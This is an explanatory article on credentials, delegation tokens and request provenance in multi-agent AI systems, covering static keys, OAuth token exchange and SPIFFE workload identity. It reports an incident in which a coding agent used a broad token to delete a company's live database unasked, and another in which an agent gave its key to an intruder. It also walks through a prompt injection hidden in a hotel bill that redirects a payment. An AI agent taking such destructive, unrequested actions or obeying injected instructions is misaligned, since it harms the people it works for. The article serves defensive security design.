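# Credentials and request provenance in multi-agent AI systems

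## How a request passes through several agents, and what shows who sent it

In a multi-agent AI system, several agents (programs built on language models) split a task and pass requests along until one calls an outside service, such as a database or a payment provider. Credentials are the secrets and tokens that get those requests accepted. Request provenance is the evidence of who started a request, which agents handled it and what authority each of them had. Operating systems and web services have for decades had to determine who may act for whom. Agents make this harder because a language model chooses its next action based on the text it receives, and some of that text comes from strangers.

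### Agents, orchestrators and tools

An agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop and acts through tools and services. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, divides each pass through the loop into planning, acting and observing the result. The model does the planning. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns the model's output into tool calls and returns the results as text. A tool is anything outside the model that the agent can call, such as a database query, an email function or a payment interface.

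The distinction between model and harness matters for credentials because the harness can hold a secret that never enters the model's text. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires that the model have no access to the agent's credentials. It also classifies an agent as a workload, the industry's term for a running program that needs its own identity. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, has adopted the paper as a draft.

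Where a task has several parts, one agent, the orchestrator, can split it up and give the parts to other agents, its sub-agents. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026 and found that few organisations build such systems on purpose. Coding is the exception: commercial coding tools already start worker agents that take on pieces of a job in parallel. (Agents also meet by accident, when two of them work on the same calendar or document for different people.)

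A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority a request draws on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists five layers of principals in order: the human user, the operator that sets up the agents, the orchestrator, the sub-agents and the tools. The operator is easy to leave out, but a company acting as operator may forbid something its employee asks for, or give an agent tools that the employee has no right to use.

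### Keys, tokens and acting for someone else

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, while authorisation determines whether that caller may do what it asks. The two can fail separately. A service can identify an agent correctly and still have no grounds for thinking that any human wanted the requested action.

The simplest credential is a static key, such as an API key. It is a secret string that the caller attaches to each request, and it stays valid until someone changes or withdraws it. Anyone who holds the key can use it. A bearer token has the same weakness but usually expires, sometimes within a minute. A key-bound token works only with proof that the caller also holds a matching private key, so a thief can't use a copied token alone. Credentials also have a scope, meaning the actions and resources they permit, and scopes tend to be coarse. Surapani and colleagues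 give the example of `email.send`, which doesn't specify the recipient or the task.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines two ways a credential can represent one party acting for another. OAuth is the family of web standards that lets a user give one application access to part of an account elsewhere without handing over a password; a trusted server, the token service, issues the tokens. Under impersonation, a service that receives the token cannot distinguish an agent acting for Alice from Alice herself. Under delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token names both Alice, as the source of the rights, and the agent, as the one using them.

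### Alice's expense claim

Alice, back from a work trip, uploads a hotel bill and two train tickets and asks her company's expense assistant to repay her. The assistant is an orchestrator. It sends the files to a receipts agent, which reads them and returns a summary with a total of £412. It then passes the summary to a payments agent with a request to repay Alice. The payments agent calls a payment service, which moves the money and writes a line in its log. What the line contains depends on the credential that came with the call:

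```
1  caller=expense-service                      pay 412.00 to acct-2291
2  caller=alice                                pay 412.00 to acct-2291
3  caller=payments-agent  on-behalf-of=alice   pay 412.00 to acct-2291
```

Three weeks later somebody notices that account 2291 isn't Alice's, and an investigator opens the payment service's log.

In the first case, every agent in the system uses one shared key, so the investigator learns little more than that something holding the expense system's key ordered the payment. The caller could have been the payments agent, working for Alice or on a colleague's claim. It could also have been the receipts agent, which has no reason to pay anyone but holds the same key, or an outsider who found the key in a code repository. SC Media, a security trade publication, illustrates the same problem with expense reports, where the log records that the agent's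 service account called the expenses interface but not whose expense prompted the call. If the expense system's own logs are complete, the investigator can match times and amounts and work backwards, but the conclusion then rests on records that the suspect software wrote. Surapani and colleagues call this problem an attribution gap, and they rate such a call as more dangerous than one with no credential because it passes every formal check.

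In the second case, the orchestrator forwards Alice's own token and each agent presents it. The payment service can then apply Alice's limits instead of those of the whole expense system, but the agents are impersonating her. The log line looks the same whether Alice pressed a button, an agent acted on her request, or a thief used a token copied from a crash report. An investigator who relies on that line alone will conclude that Alice sent £412 of company money to a stranger, which is arguably worse than having no suspect.

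(Some tokens would give the investigator a little more. Kasselman and colleagues put the user in one field, `sub`, and the agent in another, `client_id`. If the service logs both, the second name appears too. But Alice granted this token to the orchestrator, so the orchestrator's name is the one in the field, even when the payments agent makes the call.)

In the third case, a token service has issued the payments agent its own token. In the format that Jones and colleagues define, `sub` identifies Alice and the `act` field identifies the payments agent as the current actor. A second `act` nested inside the first can identify the orchestrator as the previous actor. The investigator can see that the payments agent made the payment on Alice's authority, and can go straight to that agent's records.

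Much is still uncertain. If this is a bearer token, a thief who copied it would leave the same log line as the payments agent. The token is evidence that some of Alice's rights passed to the agent, but not that Alice ever saw account number 2291. The nested names only record earlier actors, and the standard forbids a service to consider those actors when it decides on access. The error in this payment came from information the receipts agent supplied, but that agent appears nowhere because it never received authority to pay.

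### The confused deputy

Suppose the hotel bill contained an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the repayment to account 2291. The receipts agent copied the line into its summary, the orchestrator passed the summary on, and the payments agent followed the instruction. This is prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. The payments agent used its legitimate authority for the wrong party, so nobody needed to steal a credential.

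Programs had this problem long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler stored in a directory called SYSX and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. To let it save them, the staff gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to files in its own directory. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. A user who had come across that name gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

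Most of Hardy's paper is about why the obvious repairs don't work. The compiler can't refuse every file outside the user's own directory, because people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't refuse SYSX, because some users may have legitimate access to it. It can't refuse BILL by name, because SYSX holds other sensitive files and will hold more. The code was correct when its author wrote it, and it became wrong on the day somebody added the permission. (The rules for opening a file on that system eventually needed fourteen boolean operators.)

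In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. His preferred solution is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a file name, and a user without permission to write to BILL would have no capability for it to give.

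The payments agent is in much the same position. It uses Alice's authority to claim expenses and the company's authority to make payments, and it receives the account to pay as a string of characters.

The compiler also had instructions that were separate from its input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C argues that a language model has no such separation. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command where the program expects data. Developers can stop this with queries that fix in advance which part is the command. A language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so developers have no equivalent way to fix which part is the instruction. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to limit what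 a misled model can do, because they may never be able to ensure that no one misleads it.

Models differ a lot in how easily this happens. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports sandboxed tests of 27 models, with injected requests disguised as part of the user's task. Twelve cheaper models, the sort companies might run at high volume, attempted the forbidden action in 60% of trials on average. Fifteen flagship models averaged 19%, and at least one never attempted it. That model's result is encouraging, but it gives the payment service no guarantee, because the tests used a fixed set of attacks and an attacker can keep rewording. A format check on the agent's request won't catch the failures either, because an attacker's account number is in the same valid format as Alice's.

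People use "confused deputy" for two situations that need different repairs. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves it for a user who gets at something through the agent that the user couldn't reach directly. If $R$ is the set of permitted pairs of party and resource, the condition is

$$(\text{user}, \text{target}) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (\text{agent}, \text{target}) \in R.$$

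Its example is an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, and it provides them. This case is closer to Hardy's compiler, and the fix is to make the agent act with the user's permissions instead of its own.

Alice's case is different because she is entitled to a repayment and the agent is entitled to make one. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) describe this kind of situation in *Delegation Without Trust*, where they define a confused deputy as an agent with legitimate authority that injected content causes to serve the attacker. They list it separately from token theft, in which the attacker takes the credential and uses it somewhere else. The distinction is useful because a key-bound token protects against theft but not against the hotel bill, where the token's rightful holder made the call.

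A chain of agents also lets injected text spread further. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes an attacker who controls an agent with few privileges and uses it to forge a message, which an agent with more privileges acts on without checking the sender's authority. Similarly, the receipts agent's summary influences an agent that can make payments, even though the receipts agent can't make them itself.

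*DelegateGuard* (2026) attributes the problem more to the handoff than to the reading. It identifies the root cause as delegation without attenuation, meaning that authority isn't narrowed at each handoff, so a subtask inherits more authority than it needs and keeps it too long. This seems about half right in Alice's case. Limiting payment permission to the account in her personnel file would have kept the money out of account 2291, but a doctored bill could still have raised the total, as long as it stayed under whatever ceiling applied.

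### Request provenance and data provenance

Someone investigating Alice's payment has to reconstruct two histories that are easy to confuse. Request provenance covers who passed authority to whom, in this case from Alice to the orchestrator and from the orchestrator to the payments agent. Data provenance covers where the content behind the action came from. Here, the account number in the payment call came from the receipts agent's summary, which took it from the hotel's file.

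Surapani and colleagues draw these as two separate graphs, which they call the delegation graph and the provenance graph, though elsewhere they use "provenance" for records of delegation as well. The same component can have very different positions in the two graphs. The receipts agent is a side branch with permission to read some files in the delegation graph, but it is on the main path in the provenance graph. An email inbox appears in the delegation graph as something that an agent needs permission to open, and in the provenance graph as a source of text that anyone can write.

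Either history can be sound while the other is faulty. In the third log line, every delegation was genuine, but the money still went to a stranger. In the salary request, a known employee openly typed all the content, and the only fault was in whose permissions the agent used.

Sometimes both fail at once. Surapani and colleagues describe a case where a user asks an orchestrator only to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance sub-agent without the read-only limit, and the payment tool accepts the sub-agent's valid credential. If the orchestrator had passed on the limit, an enforcement point (a component outside the model that allows or refuses each action) could have refused the payment whatever the email contained. Alice's claim is harder to protect this way because the task itself is to make a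 payment. Some defences track the content itself for this reason, but the proposals that follow deal mainly with authority.

There are five of them, and they overlap. Dantuluri and Sundi, whose employer sells security software for agents, checked nine existing standards and building blocks against eight security requirements. They judged that none met all eight, so most serious designs combine several.

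- Give every agent its own short-lived workload identity, so that the payment service can tell the payments agent from the receipts agent.
- Have a token service issue a fresh token at each step, with Alice's authority and the current agent's name in it.
- Let each agent narrow its own token before passing it on, so that the payments agent receives the right to make one payment and little else.
- Keep the credentials away from the agents and send their calls through a broker, which checks each call and adds the secret itself.
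- Make every agent sign what it hands over, so that an investigator can check afterwards who passed what to whom.

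## Static keys: why they remain the default and what they have cost

All five proposed replacements for static keys have to compete with a method that already works and is easy to adopt. An engineer setting up the payments agent at Alice's company can copy an API key from the payment service's settings page, paste it into a configuration file and have the agent make a test payment within minutes.

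### The case for static keys

Nearly every service accepts static keys. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. A program called an MCP server sits between the agent and the service. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) reports that many of these servers have to ask their users for API keys because some of the services behind them don't support OAuth. Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind* reports that Microsoft's Security Copilot, an assistant for security staff, accepts an API key for three in four of its plugins. An API key is a better choice than a username and password, because attackers try stolen and common passwords in bulk.

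A static key also needs no token service, so a team has one less system to keep running. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets and recommends short-lived credentials, acknowledges that they create problems with clock drift, require a recovery plan for the system that issues them, and make debugging slower. If an agent fails to renew a token during a job, it may leave the job unfinished. Suppose the payments agent loses its access after paying Alice but before recording the payment. When it retries, it may pay her again.

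Jobs that run unattended for hours are especially exposed to this, since nobody is there to log in again. In a survey by the password company 1Password, described in Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026), a senior network administrator blamed a major outage on an agent that was using an expired credential. (The administrator also said the fault took a long time to trace because the company kept almost no records for non-human accounts. A static key wouldn't have cured that.)

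OAuth also gives developers more to get wrong. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 119 servers that use OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. Many of the flaws could expose sensitive information or let an attacker take over an account. This is a good argument for simplicity, but the study covered only servers that let any new client register itself automatically, and it had to leave out 316 that sat behind strict company access controls. It also didn't look for flaws in servers that use static keys, so it can't show that keys are safer.

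Defenders of static keys can fairly add that teams can handle them carefully. Many services let a customer restrict what a key can do. A vault, a guarded store for secrets, can hold the key and supply it only when a program starts. A team can also rotate its keys, replacing them on a schedule so that old copies stop working. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, began rotating some of its keys every week after a breach in 2025.

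Few organisations seem to replace their keys regularly. Infosecurity Magazine's *Governance Gaps Emerge as AI Agents Drive 76% Increase in NHIs* reports a 2026 survey of more than 500 security professionals, run by the SANS Institute, a training organisation. (NHIs are non-human identities, such as service accounts and API keys.) It found that 92% of organisations failed to rotate machine credentials every 90 days, for fear of breaking the accounts that depend on them. The fear is reasonable when several programs hold copies of one key, because whoever changes it has to find every copy first.

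### Why agents end up sharing a key

Static keys suited an older arrangement in which, as the Japanese technology site @IT describes it, one developer held one key for one service and knew where it was used. With agents, the person who needs the key often isn't authorized to issue it.

Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, an exploratory draft by an Anthropic engineer writing in a personal capacity, explains how this leads to sharing. Companies now create agents as the work calls for them, perhaps one for each chat channel, code repository or automated pipeline. The person who creates an agent is typically not the person authorised to set up credentials at the services it will use. At Alice's company, a manager in the Leeds office might set up a second receipts agent in five minutes, but only an administrator could give it an account at the payment service. So nobody issues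 a credential per agent, and every agent in the installation uses the one that an administrator set up at the start. The service can then no longer attribute an action to any particular agent. (Carleton would have the platform that hosts the agents vouch for each one, so that creating an agent needs no administrator.)

The draft offers no data for this account, but the surveys fit it reasonably well. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey of 228 IT and security professionals from January 2026. Agents acted through a shared or generic service account at 43% of their organisations and could act under a human user's identity at 31%. Only 36% gave an agent a dedicated identity. The answers overlap because many organisations do several of these. No single department was clearly responsible for how agents log in, and the teams that manage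 identities for the rest of the company were rarely in charge of it.

A larger and more recent survey found less sharing. *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports results from a survey of nearly 9,000 people by Postman, which makes software for building APIs. Three in ten respondents let agents use the same credentials as any other API client. The share was 43.2% at "API-first" companies, which design their interfaces before the software around them, and 23.0% at others. API-first companies have the most experience with APIs, but they may also have more agents running and more existing keys to give them, which could explain the higher share.

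### How common static keys are

*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) covers 5,205 GitHub repositories. Skverer collected them for Astrix, a company that sells credential management for agents, and used a language model to read each README file. About 53% of the servers relied on static credentials and 8.5% used OAuth. The model couldn't classify another 26.4%. Of the servers that used API keys, 79% read them from environment variables, which are plain settings on the machine where the server runs.

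These percentages are less reliable than they look. About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real MCP server, so the results are probably based on fewer than 4,000 repositories. The sample also overrepresents popular projects, and the installation instructions in a README may differ from how a company runs the program.

Zhou and colleagues, academics with no product to sell, counted running MCP servers. They searched the internet for candidates, sent each one an MCP greeting and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without a credential, 30.45% used OAuth and 29.00% used a static key or token. Among servers that required a credential, OAuth and static keys were almost equally common.

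The two OAuth counts, 8.5% and then 30% seven months later, don't show that OAuth use grew, because they measure different connections. Skverer counted the credentials a server needs to reach the service behind it, while Zhou and colleagues counted those a client has to present to the server. A server can require OAuth from the payments agent and still use one static key for every payment it sends on.

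*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) reports another independent count, from July 2026, that found 91.8% of 414 audited servers lacked OAuth. That figure combines servers that use static keys with those that use nothing, so it is weak evidence of how common the keys are.

Outside MCP, the figures come mostly from vendors. Token Security, which sells identity controls for agents, found that 51% of the external actions available to agentic chatbots used hard-coded credentials (secrets written directly into the configuration) instead of OAuth. It also found that 65.4% of the chatbots had never been used but still had live access. Its chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, discusses both figures in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* but doesn't give a sample size. He says builders hard-code keys because it is the quickest way to make a demonstration work,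 and because the business users who build many of these chatbots know about passwords and API keys but have mostly never learned what OAuth is.

In May and June 2026, 1Password surveyed 1,000 security and engineering staff at large American firms. Forty percent of the developers gave agents access that persisted after the task ended, and about a quarter wrote credentials into scripts or configuration files.

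Some of those files end up in public. GitGuardian counted 28.65 million hard-coded secrets added to public GitHub repositories in 2025, and found that code written with AI help leaked them at roughly twice the usual rate. SC Media reports that leaks of credentials for AI services rose by 81% in a year, and @IT attributes a figure of about 80% to GitGuardian. Part of that increase must come from more people having such keys.

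Astrix, Token Security, 1Password and GitGuardian all sell remedies for the problem they measured, so their exact percentages deserve little weight. Even so, the independent counts indicate that static keys are very widely used. These surveys can't show how much harm the practice causes, and the incidents are better evidence of that.

### Four incidents

Stolen AI credentials have become more valuable. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that Google's threat researchers found the average advertised price of an AI account more than doubled during 2026. The researchers also found a criminal server holding more than 23,800 secrets, including keys for AI services.

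One such theft hit METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In March 2026 a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server, through a web application that an AI had largely written. A bug silently disabled the application's Google login, leaving the system open to the internet for several days. An intruder found it and asked one of the agents for its model-provider key, which the agent revealed.

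The key worked only for public models, so METR (2026) believes it lost no sensitive information. But the intruder used the key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits, which the model's developer had given METR for free. METR's staff could see the heavy usage but didn't recognise it as theft, because they often run very large evaluations and are used to odd error messages about usage limits. Because the credits were free, no bill arrived to alert them, and at the time METR had no way to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

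A much larger theft, from Salesloft in August 2025, involved OAuth tokens. Salesloft makes Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites and connect to their customer records at Salesforce. According to Salesloft's findings, quoted by SecurityWeek, an intruder got into the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that linked customers to other services. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that Salesloft stored those tokens in its own systems. Customers had approved what looked like an ordinary Salesforce app, and the safety of their records now depended on Salesloft's cloud security as well as their own.

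The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected by the theft. The stolen tokens included refresh tokens, which a program exchanges for new access tokens when the old ones expire. An unrevoked refresh token is therefore about as useful to a thief as a static key, even if the access tokens are short-lived. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves used the tokens from about 8 August until at least 18 August, and that Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them all on 20 August.

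Cloudflare (2025) was one of the victims and published a timeline. The intruder first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce records on 12 August with the Drift integration's credential and spent several days studying how they were organised. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the evidence. Cloudflare could still reconstruct the attack almost to the second from the remaining logs, including the network addresses and the queries. But it started looking only after Salesforce and Salesloft contacted it on 23 August, six days after the copying. Until then, the attack had appeared in the logs as an approved integration reading records it had permission to read.

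The stolen text contained more keys, because customers had pasted credentials into their support requests. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens there. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them. Larsen and colleagues think collecting credentials was the main purpose of the campaign.

The third case is a flaw with no known victims. In October 2025 the security company AppOmni told ServiceNow, whose software runs IT and personnel services for large organisations, about a weakness in how outside programs connected to its AI agents. Those connections relied on a single secret that never changed and was the same for every customer. The secret alone was of little use to an attacker, but the software also accepted an email address as proof of which user was calling. Anyone with the secret and an administrator's email address could act as that administrator and have an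 agent create a new account with full privileges. The records would presumably have named the administrator, as in the second line of the payment log.

ServiceNow fixed the flaw within a week, and the details became public in January 2026. An assessment from that month in GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* lists known exploitation as "none".

The fourth case, in April 2026, involved no theft. A coding agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, found on a developer's machine a token for the company's account at Railway, a cloud hosting provider. Abdelwahab gives Railway's version of events in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*: nobody had told the agent to delete a database, but it decided that deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated and used the token to delete the volume where the company kept its live data. PocketOS's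 founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the company had created the token only to manage custom domain names.

Railway had issued the token with account scope, the broadest it offers, and Railway (2026) describes the token as long-lived. The agent needed only one call to delete the data. Railway's interface treated that call like any other from a developer's command line or an automated deployment, so an investigator couldn't have told from the token that an agent was responsible. Tom's Hardware quotes Crane announcing on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data. Railway now holds every such deletion for 48 hours, during which the customer can undo it.

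### Long life, broad scope and sharing

People often treat these incidents as a single argument against static keys, but the keys failed in different ways and call for different repairs.

Most of the damage at METR happened because a stolen key kept working for three weeks, even though it gave access to nothing confidential. Expiring or rotating credentials shortens that period, and METR has since reduced the lifetimes of some of its own. Shorter lifetimes alone might not have been enough, because the intruder had also set up a separate way back into the researcher's server and could perhaps have taken each new key until METR shut the server down. A spending limit would have reduced the loss however long the key lasted. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where the provider allows them.

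The main fault at PocketOS was the token's broad scope. A shorter lifetime might have helped if the token had happened to expire before the agent found it, but a new token with the same permissions could have deleted the same data. The natural fix is a narrower token, and Abdelwahab says Railway already offered some but didn't make the choice obvious. Even those might not have been narrow enough. Railway limits them to a workspace, a project or an environment, which restricts where a token works more than what it can do there. A token for the live project might still have allowed the deletion. PocketOS needed a token that could only change domain names. The 48-hour delay is a different kind of fix, since it makes a mistake reversible without narrowing the token.

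Drift's tokens were too broad in a similar way. A company that added a chat window to its website probably didn't expect that the credential behind it would let someone copy the text of its support cases.

The ServiceNow secret is the clearest example of harm from sharing. Frequent rotation wouldn't have fixed the problem, because every new customer would still have received the current secret. Each customer needed its own secret, and the software needed better proof of who was calling than an email address.

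When agents inside one company share a static key, the key doesn't show which agent acted. It is also harder to rotate, so it stays in use longer. Giving each agent its own static key would solve much of this but not all of it. According to Biometric Update, the US standards agency NIST has warned that a static key doesn't prove the identity of whoever presents it.

The obstacle is the work of issuing separate keys. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 43% of organisations needed between one and ten days of engineering effort to handle authentication and credentials for a typical agent. That may be tolerable for an expense assistant that will run for years, but it's unworkable for a coding tool that starts a dozen worker agents and closes them ten minutes later.

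## The workload view: give every agent its own short-lived identity

Ordinary programs posed the same problem before agents did. A large company may run thousands of programs that start and stop all day, too many for administrators to issue each one a key by hand. Engineers therefore built systems that issue credentials automatically, and Kasselman and colleagues argue that agents should use those systems too.

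According to the July 2026 version of the draft, an agent needs what any other workload needs: a name, credentials that prove the name, and a way to obtain and renew those credentials without human help. The draft calls the whole set of functions an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) and requires exactly one identifier for each agent. It describes static API keys as "an antipattern for agent identity." WIMSE, the IETF's working group on workload identity, is now developing the draft as `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`.

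Lombardo, in *Assembly Required*, calls the underlying problem an "assembly gap". Lombardo, who works at AWS and co-wrote the draft, had watched several IETF groups design agent identity from scratch, down to new token formats, when existing standards already covered most of it. The draft accordingly defines no new protocol and explains how to combine the old ones. (Most of the six authors work for companies that sell identity products built on those standards.)

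*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), which proposes its own architecture, also found no existing design that combined a verifiable agent identity with trust between organisations and a permission check on every tool call. It also criticises the individual components, arguing that none was designed for a program whose behaviour depends on its current model and system prompt.

Some of the pieces are also unfinished. Members of the IETF's WIMSE group were still discussing a draft of its proof tokens on their mailing list in September (IETF, 2026). *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that SPIFFE, the main standard for workload identity, is well established, but that the method for using it to log in to an OAuth server is still a draft. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) criticised an early version of AIMS because its security section still read "TODO". In the July version,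 that section is short and mainly refers readers to the standards AIMS combines.

In a June 2026 review, which Bu (2026) quotes in full, Yaron Sheffer supported the work but wanted it to explain when an agent can rely on workload identity alone and when it also needs OAuth. Sheffer suggested that workload identity alone should be enough for calls inside one company where the agent isn't acting for anyone else.

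### How the payments agent gets its certificate

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone) is an open standard for naming workloads and proving those names. SPIRE is the most widely used software for running it. At Alice's company, the payments agent's name might be `spiffe://expenses.example/payments-agent`, where `expenses.example` is the trust domain, the group of workloads that one issuer vouches for.

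An administrator first registers the name, along with the properties a process must have to receive it, such as running under a particular user account. After that, as SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains, the software does the rest:

1. A helper program starts on each machine and proves to the SPIRE server which machine it is on. On Amazon's cloud it hands over an identity document from AWS, and the server checks this with AWS. (The documentation calls the helper an "agent", though it contains no language model.)
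2. The server sends the helper the registered names that belong on that machine. The helper requests a certificate for each, the server signs them, and the helper stores them.
3. The payments agent starts and asks the helper for its identity. It presents no password, because it doesn't have one.
4. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and looks up how that process is running.
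5. If the properties match the registration, the helper gives the payments agent its certificate and the matching private key.

Steps 1 and 4 are called attestation. The evidence comes from the cloud provider and the operating system, so the payments agent doesn't have to prove its own identity, and nobody has to put an initial secret in its configuration file. Otsuka and colleagues point out that another process on the same machine can't get the payments agent's certificate just by requesting it. If the receipts agent runs under a different user account, its request fails the check in step 4.

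The certificate is short-lived. Red Hat's demonstration, *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026), uses a lifetime of one hour, and the software replaces each certificate automatically. This removes much of the risk that a credential will expire halfway through a job, as long as the issuer stays up. Kasselman and colleagues also treat each renewal as a new check, so an issuer can refuse to renew the certificate of a machine that no longer meets the company's requirements.

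### Why a copied token fails elsewhere

The payments agent shows its certificate to every service it calls, but it proves its identity with a private key that it keeps secret. The usual method is mutual TLS, in which the agent and the payment service each present a certificate when they connect and prove that they hold the matching private key. Someone who copied the agent's certificate from a log couldn't impersonate the agent, because they wouldn't have its key.

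Mutual TLS covers only one connection, though. Many companies put a gateway or load balancer in front of their services, and the agent's connection ends there. The payment service then sees a connection from the gateway. The remedy is to attach the proof to the request itself. WIMSE's version uses two tokens, simplified here:

```
identity token   name=payments-agent   public-key=K   expires=10:00:00   signed by the issuer
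proof token      for=payment-service   id=81c4        expires=09:15:30   signed with K's private key
```

The agent makes a new proof for each request. Each proof contains a hash, or short fingerprint, of the identity token, so no one can pair the proof with a different token.

Suppose a thief copies both tokens at 09:15. The identity token is valid for another 45 minutes, but the thief can't make a new proof without the private key. The old proof fails at any other service because it names the payment service. It also fails at the payment service if that service keeps a record of the proofs it has received. Otherwise, the thief has thirty seconds to repeat the request. Kasselman and colleagues warn about this kind of replay and offer an alternative, HTTP Message Signatures, in which the agent signs the request's address and a hash of its content. A thief then couldn't change the amount or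 the account number without invalidating the signature.

DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) applies the same idea to OAuth tokens. The program creates its own key pair, the token service writes a hash of the public key into the access token, and the program signs a small proof for each request. The proof shows that the caller holds the matching private key. Attestation adds evidence of what the program is and where it runs, which DPoP alone does not provide.

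Adopting SPIFFE doesn't guarantee this protection, because one of its formats, the JWT-SVID, is a plain bearer token. An attacker who steals both a key-bound token and its private key can also use them anywhere. Key-bound tokens might have protected Drift's customers, but only if the intruder in Drift's cloud environment couldn't also reach the keys. Kasselman and colleagues suggest keeping keys in special hardware to make them harder to steal. But an attacker who controls the payments agent's process doesn't need to steal anything, because SPIRE will keep supplying that process with new certificates.

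### Using the identity at another company's service

The payment service at Alice's company can check SPIFFE certificates if the company's engineers set it up to do so. A service run by another company usually can't. Workload identity federation solves this by having the outside service trust Alice's company's issuer and exchange the credential from that issuer for one of its own.

OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes a process in which an administrator first creates a service account at OpenAI and a rule about which outside identities may use it. The agent later presents a token from its own platform. OpenAI verifies the token, checks the rule and returns a short-lived access token for the service account. The company deploying the agent doesn't have to run SPIRE. OpenAI's *Configuring workload identity federation for AWS* explains how to use a token that AWS issues to a program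 running on its cloud.

Anthropic offers much the same for Claude, according to a summary of its documentation in AppSec Adventures' *Claude Platform documentation about Workload Identity Federation* (2026). Anthropic accepts identities from Google Cloud, GitHub Actions, Okta and several other systems. Lombardo lists Snowflake, a data-storage company, as a third provider, and sees all three as putting the AIMS model into real products.

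In *Everyone wants SPIFFE. Can You Afford to Build SPIRE Right?*, Kanoon is much less optimistic and writes that SPIFFE has "no path" to outside services such as Snowflake, Salesforce and GitHub. Kanoon works for Aembit, which sells an alternative to building a SPIRE system. Lombardo's account suggests that the claim is wrong, or at least out of date, for Snowflake. But Kanoon is probably right about most services, and an agent that calls them will still need an OAuth credential or a static key.

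Static keys can also remain in use unnoticed after a migration. Defakto's *Tutorial* warns that if an old OpenAI key is still in a program's environment settings, OpenAI's software uses the key and skips the federation. The program keeps working, so nobody has a reason to check which credential it uses.

Federation doesn't guarantee that each agent has its own identity either. If an administrator lets twenty agents use the same service account, they may be as hard for the receiving service to tell apart as they were with a shared key.

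### Accepting an agent at first sight

OpenAI's method requires an administrator to set up the account and the rule in advance. Companies began sharing keys because they had to wait for an administrator, and Carleton's Workload Authorization Grant is meant to remove that wait.

Under this proposal, an administrator at Alice's company tells the payment provider once to trust the issuer at the platform that hosts the company's agents. When the manager in Leeds creates a second receipts agent, the platform gives it a permanent identifier. The first time that agent needs access, the platform signs a grant containing the identifier and some properties, such as the agent's groups and roles. Because the provider trusts the issuer, it must accept this agent even though it has never dealt with it before. The provider exchanges the grant for a short-lived access token. The agent gets the permissions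 that the administrator has attached to those properties, so a receipts agent might get none.

Retiring an agent is equally simple: the platform stops signing grants for it. The agent's remaining access can last at most

$$t_{\text{grant}} + t_{\text{token}},$$

where $t_{\text{grant}}$ is the time left on its last grant and $t_{\text{token}}$ is the lifetime of an access token. The grant in Carleton's example lasts five minutes. If access tokens lasted an hour, a retired agent would lose access within 65 minutes. The platform has no way yet to tell the provider that an agent has gone for good.

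This design puts a lot of trust in the platform, since anyone who controlled its signing key could invent agents with any properties they liked. Carleton limits the damage by requiring a separate issuer for each customer. The grant is still a bearer token, because Carleton has left proof of possession for later, along with most of the security section. The proposal is an exploratory individual draft that describes no shipped product, and Carleton isn't sure it should be a separate document. It covers only agents acting on their own behalf, which leaves out requests like Alice's.

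### What counts as one agent

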